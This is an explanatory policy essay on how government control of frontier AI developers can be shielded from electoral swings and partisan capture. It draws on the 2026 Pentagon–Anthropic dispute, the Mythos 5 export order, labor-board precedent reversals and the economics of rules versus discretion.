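# Insulating public control of AI developers from electoral swings and partisan capture

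## What public control of AI developers means and who exercises it

Public control of AI developers means any lasting power a government holds over what these companies build or release. A government can exercise that power by owning the companies, setting rules for them, testing their models, buying from them, or controlling their exports. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known.

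Each new government inherits the control over AI developers that earlier governments built up. It can then try to change four things: the people in charge, the mandate (a body's tasks and legal powers), the funding, and individual decisions, such as whether a model may be sold or a test report published. It can change the people by appointing and dismissing them, and the decisions by making them itself or pressuring whoever does. Rules that make such changes slower, harder or more visible are called insulation. How many of the four a new government can change without anyone else's consent depends a good deal on the form of control.

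### Full or part ownership

A state-owned company is a business, with its own accounts and legal identity, in which the state has enough votes to choose the board. One example is Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, which was launched in May 2025 at the initiative of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It develops an Arabic large language model and works on data centres and cloud computing. Al Majalla's *HUMAIN* named the Public Investment Fund (PIF) as the company's sole owner. In October 2025, PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, announced a plan for Aramco to buy a significant minority stake while PIF kept the majority (PIF and Aramco, 2025).

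PIF is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of shares, bonds and other investments that managers invest on the state's behalf. Many such funds get their money from oil income and others from budget surpluses, and their purposes also differ. The United States has planned its own fund, and the Wilson Center's *Building a US Sovereign Fund* treats the fund's purpose as the most pressing question. Where a fund stands between ministers and a company, as PIF does with HUMAIN, a government can steer the company by steering the fund.

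A new government with a controlling stake can replace the directors, who appoint the chief executive. It can also rewrite the company's stated purpose, put in capital or take out dividends, and, unless the law forbids it, tell managers what to do about a particular product. A small stake without special rights gives it a few votes and the option to sell. The American proposals of 2026 cover most of the range between these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested giving 5 percent of equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*), while Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a public fund with half the stock of the largest AI firms.

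The US government already owns stakes in other companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cited an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private firms, including the chipmaker Intel. Earlier American stakes were mostly rescue measures. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* lists a failing bank in 1984, banks and the carmaker GM in 2008 and 2009, and airlines during the pandemic. The government generally planned to give up those stakes once the crisis had passed, so it has little experience of passing a permanent shareholding from one party's administration to the other's.

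### Golden shares and board seats

A golden share is a small stake, or a single share, that gives a government a veto over specified company decisions. Britain secured one in the postal company Royal Mail when the Czech-based EP Group took it over in 2025. The veto covers moving the headquarters or the tax domicile, according to Caixin Global's *With golden shares, governments rewrite the M&A rulebook* (2026). A board seat gives the government a voice and a vote inside the company instead of a veto, but governments often get both.

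In April 2021, three Chinese state groups paid 2 million yuan (about €274,000) for 1 percent of the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) describes the terms, citing company documents. The stake came with the right to nominate one of the unit's three directors. The other two can outvote the state's nominee on some matters, but the bylaws give the nominee control over content on the company's Chinese platforms, including the power to approve or block the appointment of the chief censor. These rights cover news and video, but a government could use the same kind of arrangement to control model releases.

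A new government that inherits a golden share controls only the decisions listed in the share's terms, and it can appoint its own person to any board seat that comes with the share. Expanding the list requires the company's agreement or a new law. The government usually has little control over the company's money, though the government-appointed director at ByteDance has a say on investment plans and the allocation of profits.

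Saudi Arabia and China are examples of how state ownership and golden shares work in AI. Because no election in either country can put a rival party in charge, they provide no evidence of how either form of control fares when an election changes who governs.

### Licensing and regulation

Regulation means binding rules that a public body enforces with penalties. Licensing is the stricter form, in which a developer needs permission before it may train or release a model. The main example of regulation is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can impose fines.

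Many countries give regulation to independent agencies, such as central banks, which legislators create to do a defined job outside the direct command of ministers or a president. The usual protections are fixed terms for the agency's leaders, limits on dismissing them, and sometimes an income that does not depend on the annual budget. Many other regulators have none of these protections and sit inside an ordinary ministry. The EU's AI Office is likewise part of the European Commission.

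How much a new government can change depends on where the rules come from. If the rules are in a statute, only a vote of the legislature can change an agency's mandate, though its personnel and funding may be easier to change. An agency's independence, where it has any, keeps ministers out of individual decisions. Rules based on a president's order are far easier to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that President Joe Biden signed an order on the safe development of AI in October 2023 and that President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

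### Government testing

A testing body obtains a model, often before its release, and measures what it can do, such as whether it can find and exploit security flaws. The US testing center, a small unit of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); it began as AISI and was CAISI until autumn 2026.

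The center can advise but not compel. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. An administration can therefore replace its leader, change its tasks, or decide what it publishes without a vote in Congress. In 2026 the administration replaced the leader, and in June of that year it stopped the center from releasing its assessments of models. Congress has some control over funding because it appropriates the center's $10 million a year, but a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

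Trump opened a second channel for testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which deals with hacking ability. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. This window comes before the release to partners, which is earlier than the review before public release that Lichtenberg and others described.

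The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside checks the result. A new president could change this arrangement by choosing another director, or end it by revoking the order.

### Purchasing and export rules

Governments buy a great deal of AI, so they can set terms that developers must meet to win their business. In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that any system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

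Export rules let a government forbid the transfer of goods or technology abroad without its permission. In 2026 the Trump administration used them against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer reports that the outcome came from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The testing center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

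Procurement and export controls work mainly through decisions about individual contracts or products. A new government can usually use them differently without new legal authority, because the law already gives officials wide discretion. The government appoints these officials and strongly influences how much agencies spend on AI.

The export case is also relevant to how voluntary American testing is. A developer may decline a test, but it knows that the same government can block a model in another way. It is hard to say how much that knowledge drives cooperation, and the Congressional Research Service listed the effect on industry compliance among the matters Congress might want to examine.

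### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from politicians that the law gives a body. Anyone can look up who appoints its head, for how long, on what grounds the head can be dismissed, and who sets the budget. Actual independence is how far the body decides without political direction. Observers have to infer this from its conduct, for example from decisions that stood even though they displeased a minister.

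Legal protection does not guarantee independence in practice, and some bodies are independent without it. The leaders of a body with strong statutory protection may still do what the governing party wants because they owe their careers to it or fear for their budget. Other bodies have no protection but may work undisturbed for years because no politician cares to interfere. The US testing center was at first close to this second situation, but its position shifted without any change in the law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same article called the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Critics feared that its findings would be altered or muted, while others thought that closeness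 to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

That second view concerns influence rather than independence. Britain's AI Security Institute, the nearest counterpart to the US center, has no regulatory powers either, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer judged the institute more influential within its own government than the US center is within the US government. Its closeness to the prime minister may well be part of the reason.

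### The position in December 2026

American testing of frontier models remains voluntary. In August the White House finished the testing framework that the June order called for, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, though Congress could still require either by law.

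Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September with four commitments and no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that each had since agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

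No plan for public ownership of the leading American AI developers has become law, but the idea has some unexpected support. Trump spoke favourably of government stakes in June, days after Sanders announced his bill. By November, Wu (2026) could write in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that Washington "has decided that it wants to own a piece" of AI, though it had not yet chosen a mechanism.

Britain relies on its institute, which has a much larger budget than the American center. ABC News put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer, which counted the loan, put it at just over one-sixth. The difference shows in the developers' own safety documents. Those for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the US center found. The European Union has the strongest legal position of the three because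 its overseer can enforce duties that developers did not volunteer for. An election in a single member state cannot remove those duties, since amending the AI Act requires approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments.

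## Electoral swings, partisan capture and legitimate changes of policy

Elections exist to change what governments do, so a government does nothing wrong merely by using these powers differently from its predecessor. But an honest change of priorities and an abuse of office can look the same from outside, because either may lead to a withdrawn rule, a dismissed official or a blocked model.

An electoral swing is a change in oversight that follows from a change in who governs, without a change in the evidence about risk. For example, Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, though no new finding about AI had prompted it. This was also a legitimate change of policy. The 2024 Republican platform had promised it, it applied to every developer, and people can weigh the same evidence differently, in which case an election decides whose judgment prevails. Swings become dangerous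 mainly when they are repeated, because nobody can then count on a rule outliving the government that made it.

Partisan capture is the use of a public body to serve the governing party's interests instead of the body's legal purpose, by rewarding friends, punishing opponents or seeking votes. A party that wins an election may set policy within the law, or change the law, but it may not use a safety regulator to punish an AI company for backing the other side, even if many voters would approve.

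Industry capture occurs when firms steer the public body that oversees them. It can happen without an election, and it can be hard to distinguish from a policy that voters chose. For example, a party may campaign openly for lighter rules and then let the largest firms write them.

American courts have long had to judge when a change of policy is legitimate, and they allow a new administration to reverse a rule if it can explain why. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. All nine justices held that the agency had failed to explain why it dropped the airbag option. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of them, added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits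 of its rules.

### Four tests

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Had the government published a standard before it acted, so that a firm could know what would bring on the penalty?
2. Did it treat firms in the same position alike?
3. Did it give reasons that a court or an outside expert could check?
4. Had the evidence about risk changed?

A government that singled out one firm without having a standard or giving its reasons may well be retaliating against that firm. A policy change without new evidence is much weaker grounds for suspicion, because it suggests only an electoral swing. All four questions can miss industry capture, since a regulator can publish a lax standard, apply it evenly and defend it at length. Detecting capture requires asking who drafted the standard and who pays the regulator.

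The demand for checkable reasons has a firm legal basis. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court required "reasons that can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted that passage against the Pentagon in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

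American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those terms in force, after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

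On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it, because Anthropic was essential to national security.

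Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on any commercial activity between Anthropic and companies that do business with the military.

The government gave its reasons on 2 March in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that terms stricter than the law gave the company a veto over operations. He also complained that Anthropic had claimed an approval role in operational decisions and had questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations. Michael explained both complaints in later court declarations. According to him, Anthropic's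 leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The questioning was a remark by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The underlying concern is serious, because a commander would be right to worry about a tool whose maker might have to be consulted before it is used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the uncertainty that follows when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An early critique in Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation but also granted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

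But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The lawsuits concern the designation, which rested on two laws that different courts review.

The first is a 2010 procurement law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that openly stated contract terms do not amount to sabotage or subversion. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, which the company has no technical means to do. The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's criticism of the government in the press. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic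 for protected speech.

The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from other dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Justice Department lawyers had already told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work.

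The other law dates from 2018, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

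The appeals judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which extends to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas took it to mean skilful arrangement or control, with no bad motive needed, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive immediately becomes a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both readings. CCIA, a technology trade body, had backed Anthropic in court, as had 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees. Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting the government.

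The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict between the courts. Government lawyers had made this point after losing in August, in a filing that called the designations "distinct agency actions" and is quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The rest of the conflict stems from how much each court deferred to the Pentagon. The appeals majority deferred more on assessments of national security, and it rejected both Anthropic's constitutional and statutory claims. Lin accepted that deference was due but found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

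Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier faults the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

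If the Pentagon had only refused to buy, its decision would have done well on the four questions and been an ordinary change of purchasing policy. Hegseth's January memo was a published standard that covered every AI contract, and anyone could assess the reason for it.

The designation does much worse. Suppliers had no published standard warning them that their terms of use could make them a security risk, and past practice suggested that they would not. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no company had publicly received the designation under the 2010 law before 2026. The only public use of the 2018 law had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and it covered only intelligence contracts. The Pentagon wrote down its reasons after announcing the result, and Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued. The evidence about Claude had not changed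 either, since the record contains no supply-chain concern from before the announcement.

The dispute is over equal treatment. The government itself treated Anthropic's technology as comparable to its rivals', but Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's about contract terms. If the terms are what matter, Anthropic was not in the same position as the others, and treating it differently was fair. That argument supports giving the contract to another supplier, but it offers little support for a ban on unrelated commerce.

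This was not an electoral swing, because the same administration signed the July 2025 agreement and denounced the company seven months later. Trump's language and the finding of retaliation bring it close to partisan capture. But that finding comes from one trial judge, and the parallel designation remains in force for now.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, after two months of limited release and briefings to officials. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's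 *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sorting users by nationality was too difficult, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish a justification for the order, but its reported reasons are serious. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, wrote that Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak that bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards in a way that threatened national security. The White House then worried that China might gain access. If the report was right, each further day of open access carried a risk, and a long consultation would have been a poor response.

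Critics objected mostly to how the government acted. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, accepts that officials have clear reasons to fear the wide release of tools for cyberattack. But he calls the government's actions unilateral and opaque, notes the lack of published standards, and points out that the actions applied to one company when its direct competitors may have been in the same position. Anthropic said the letter did not detail the security concern. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts protested that the order had undermined defensive work without a compelling justification. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should have such a power. In a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set by statute that is "transparent,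 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order was lifted in much the same way as it had been imposed. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. An economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day. The notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced, contained no reason for the decision.

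The evidence for this decision was stronger than for the supply-chain designation, because officials apparently did learn something new about the model. But the government disclosed less of its reasoning. Lin had a thin record to examine in August, whereas in June the public had to choose between evidence the government kept secret and what Wilf-Townsend calls the company's "self-interested rebuttal". Secrecy can be justified when the evidence concerns a working method of attack. Even then, an expert body with security clearance could have vouched for the decision, but the US testing center, which seems to have tested the model, had little say.

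The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which counts against the charge that it simply singled out Anthropic. Still, a delay harms a developer much less than the shutdown of a product its customers already use, and without a published standard nobody can say whether the two models posed the same risk. Amazon's part is also hard to interpret, because the company is both a large investor in Anthropic and an AI developer itself. The June order may have been an honest emergency measure, badly explained, or it may have been partly a result of the quarrel that began in February. The public record is not enough to establish which, and a published standard, with reasons that an expert could check, would have made it much easier to tell.

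### The labor board's reversals

The National Labor Relations Board, a much older American body, shows what swings look like without the secrecy. It decides who may form a union in most of the private sector and what counts as an unfair labor practice. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and by custom three come from the president's party. The board makes most of its policy by deciding individual cases, so a new majority can overturn the old one's precedents as soon as a suitable case arrives.

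The US National Labor Relations Board has repeatedly changed its position on whether graduate students who teach at private universities are employees with a right to unionise. In 2000, in a case about New York University, it held that they were. A majority appointed by George W. Bush held the opposite in 2004, in *Brown University*, and the board reversed itself again in 2016, under Barack Obama, in *Columbia University*. The board also ruled against a right to use an employer's email system for union organising in 2007, for it in 2014 and against it again in 2019. Congress did not change the relevant statutory wording in those years.

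The board does well on three of the four questions. It publishes its standards, applies them to every employer in the same position, and explains its decisions in long opinions, usually with a dissent, that courts can review. It does badly on evidence, since little had happened on campuses between 2000 and 2004 to show that teaching assistants were not workers. The two majorities read the same statute with different sympathies, which made the change a nearly pure electoral swing.

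There is a good case that this is democracy working. Congress defined "employee" in the 1935 act largely by repeating the word, and it has seldom returned to the subject, so somebody else has to decide who counts as an employee. That question is mostly about values, and presidents differ openly about unions, so a board that ignored elections would be imposing its own view.

The argument against the reversals is that they lead employers and unions to plan around the next appointment instead of the law. An employer who dislikes a ruling has reason to litigate until the majority changes. Unions also delay. In early 2018, when the board had a Republican majority, unions at Yale, Boston College and the University of Chicago withdrew their petitions to represent graduate students so that the new members would not have a chance to overturn *Columbia*. Each reversal looks legitimate on its own, but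 the series is a failure, and Congress is more to blame than the board because it could end the reversals by amending a definition.

The comparison is only partly reassuring for AI oversight. A union that loses its legal standing can petition again under the next majority, but a dangerous model released while oversight is lax may be impossible to recall, particularly if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

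### When protection against one danger feeds another

The labor board would swing less if presidents had less say over its members, but someone else would then have more. The people who follow such a body closely between elections are the ones it regulates, and they would face less competition for its attention if politicians had less influence over it.

An AI regulator would be more exposed to this because the companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge. The US testing center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. An overseer needs such people to do its job, but one that hires mostly from developers, depends on them for access to models and expects its staff to return to them may come to see risk the way they do, even if nobody bribes or instructs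 it.

Auditors are less independent of a company when it pays them. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors checked factories' pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution, even though they had plenty of distance from politicians. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports grew more accurate and pollution fell.

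Putting a regulator back under political control can loosen the industry's grip on it, but it also gives companies more to gain from befriending whoever governs. American presidents gained more of that control in June 2026, when the Supreme Court let them dismiss independent commissioners over policy in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Wilf-Townsend thinks it is hard to know what the AI market will look like in five or ten years, but he sees the makings of an industry dominated by a handful of very large firms. He warns that such an industry could enter what the economist Luigi Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle", in which firms use market power to gain political power, and political power to gain more market power. An administration that treats Anthropic harshly today could later do unusual favours for it or one of its rivals, which would be both partisan capture and industry capture.

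Rules that slow politicians down also protect whatever is already in place. If the largest developers shaped a standard, the vote threshold or waiting period that protects it from a vindictive minister will equally protect it from a government elected to tighten it. Procedural requirements can also delay a justified intervention. The 2018 supply-chain law ordinarily gives a company 30 days' notice and an opportunity to respond, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Those 30 days would have helped Anthropic in March. But if the same rule had applied in June and Amazon's report was right, Mythos 5 would have stayed open to anyone with the jailbreak until mid-July.

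## The argument for insulation and the democratic objection to it

People who want to insulate AI oversight should explain what benefit justifies the delay, since anything that slows a vindictive minister will sometimes slow a justified intervention too. Their case usually has three premises: governments are tempted to sacrifice long-run safety for short-run gain, parties that may soon lose office can do better by constraining both themselves and their successors, and elected politicians can properly delegate AI safety. Economists and political scientists developed these ideas for other fields, above all central banking, and some of the ideas fit AI better than others.

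### The temptation to give way later

Kydland and Prescott (1977) used the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for levees. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they expect that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building levees to letting families be flooded, so they build, and army engineers later put up the levees. Each of the government's decisions is the best one available at the time, but the outcome is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself at the start.

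Their main case was inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where k is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expected. When people expect none, a small surprise looks cheap. Workers and firms know this and raise their expectations, until a further surprise would cost the government more than it gained. By then nobody is surprised, unemployment is back at its natural rate, and the country has inflation with nothing to show for it. A government that was unable to inflate would have had the same unemployment and stable prices. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* credits the line of research that began with this paper for its authors' 2004 Nobel Prize.

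Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account, and they wrote that the problem was "not due to myopia", though people often retell it as a story about short-sighted politicians. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even among households with identical tastes. Electing wiser people would not remove it. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, adds short horizons as a second problem, because a politician seeks popularity now, while an official's reputation depends on doing the assigned job.

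The flood-plain problem may also arise with frontier AI. A government can announce that it will block any model that fails a safety test. But once a developer has spent billions training a model, and banks and the armed forces have made plans around it, blocking it does far more damage than discouraging the project would have. Developers who foresee this have less reason to spend on safety. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits this account only in part, because the government was willing to shut off models already on sale, though it soon relented.

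Investors also face a commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were holding back from investing in new sources because they expected price controls, and Jamison (2026), in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, describes the same worry about data centres that take years to pay for themselves. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, argues that even a bad regime is better than an unstable one, because companies can plan around a rule they dislike but not around one that changes every four years. This is a good argument for stability but does little to support safety, since a lax rule that never changed would also suit investors.

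Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the problem they described was a set of rules, not an independent agency. They wanted the rules to be simple enough that anyone could see a deviation, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules that would take effect after a two-year delay. The Cato Institute's *Reforming the Federal Reserve* still favors rules, and decisions by Congress, over the discretion of a "quasi-independent" body.

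Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, because nobody expects such a person to create surprise inflation. The drawback is that the banker does too little to protect jobs when a large supply shock hits, such as a sudden jump in the oil price. Rogoff's ideal appointee therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later showed that a suitable explicit inflation target can do better than such a banker, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next.

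Each remedy is harder to use for AI. A rule precise enough to bind a government would soon be out of date. A government could appoint overseers who care more about safety than the average voter does, but the drawback Rogoff identified grows with the size of the surprises, and AI produces large ones. An explicit target requires a measurable outcome, which is harder to define for AI.

### Why a party would tie its successor's hands

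Even if commitment is worth having, politicians would have to give up power to create it. Fear of what their successors will do gives them a reason to. Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist Papers* that a successor often treats undoing a predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert". The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory on that fear in 1989. In his theory, a group that wins power can design an agency as it likes, but whoever wins next will control it. So the group writes detailed statutes, staffs the agency with professionals who resist interference, limits the number of political appointees and gives the courts a larger role.

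Moe thought the results were often bad. The winners choose structures they would never want on technical grounds, and the losers, who usually have some say, press for arrangements that let them delay the agency or interfere with it later. In the example summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, unions secured awkward mechanisms for forcing the US workplace safety agency to act, and business secured a deliberately fragmented structure. An AI regulator produced by a similar bargain could be well protected but ineffective.

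Moe's theory also implies that uncertainty about the next election makes politicians insulate their policies. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, tested this implication with a formal model and found that it only partly holds. In the model, two groups compete for power repeatedly. The one in office carries out its own programme and chooses whether to scrap its rival's. A group gets 1 when only its own programme is running, 0 when only the rival's is, and some value b when both are. Each group leaves the other's programme alone until the other breaks this truce, and then retaliates permanently.

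The truce holds if b is at least 1 − d × q, where d is the weight a group gives to the next term relative to this one and q is the weaker group's chance of winning. If d is 0.9 and both groups are equally likely to win, b must be at least 0.55. If one group wins 80 percent of the time, b must be at least 0.82, because the stronger group has little reason to fear retaliation. Uncertainty about who will govern therefore makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of what Moe's account suggests.

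When de Figueiredo lets the groups insulate their programmes at some sacrifice, both do so if the sacrifice is small and neither does if it is very large. In between, only the group that rarely wins insulates. The published version, de Figueiredo (2002), concludes that in systems with many veto points, such as the American system, only electorally weak groups will insulate their programmes, and that the conditions for insulation are rare. Where a single majority can repeal anything, as in Britain's Parliament, a statute offers little protection and stability depends on the truce.

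### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when two parties would both accept an insulated overseer. Suppose a lenient party wants AI rules of strictness 0 and a strict party wants strictness 1. Without insulation, whichever party governs sets the rules it wants. An insulated body would hold strictness at 0.5.

Suppose that a party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants. The compromise then gives each party a loss of 0.5² = 0.25. Without insulation, a party that governs with probability *p* has a loss of 0 when it governs and 1 when its rival does, so its expected loss is 1 − *p*. It prefers the compromise when 1 − *p* is more than 0.25, or when *p* is below 0.75. Its rival governs with probability 1 − *p*, so by the same reasoning the rival prefers the compromise when *p* is above 0.25. Both parties therefore prefer the compromise when *p*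 is between 0.25 and 0.75.

If loss is plain distance, each party loses 0.5 under the compromise, while the expected losses without it stay the same. One party now wants the deal only when *p* is below 0.5 and the other only when it is above 0.5, so they never both strictly gain.

| Chance that the strict party governs | Strict party's expected loss without insulation | Lenient party's expected loss without insulation | Who prefers 0.5 (squared distance) | Who prefers 0.5 (plain distance) |
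|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | Neither; both are indifferent |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both | Lenient party only |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | Lenient party only | Lenient party only |

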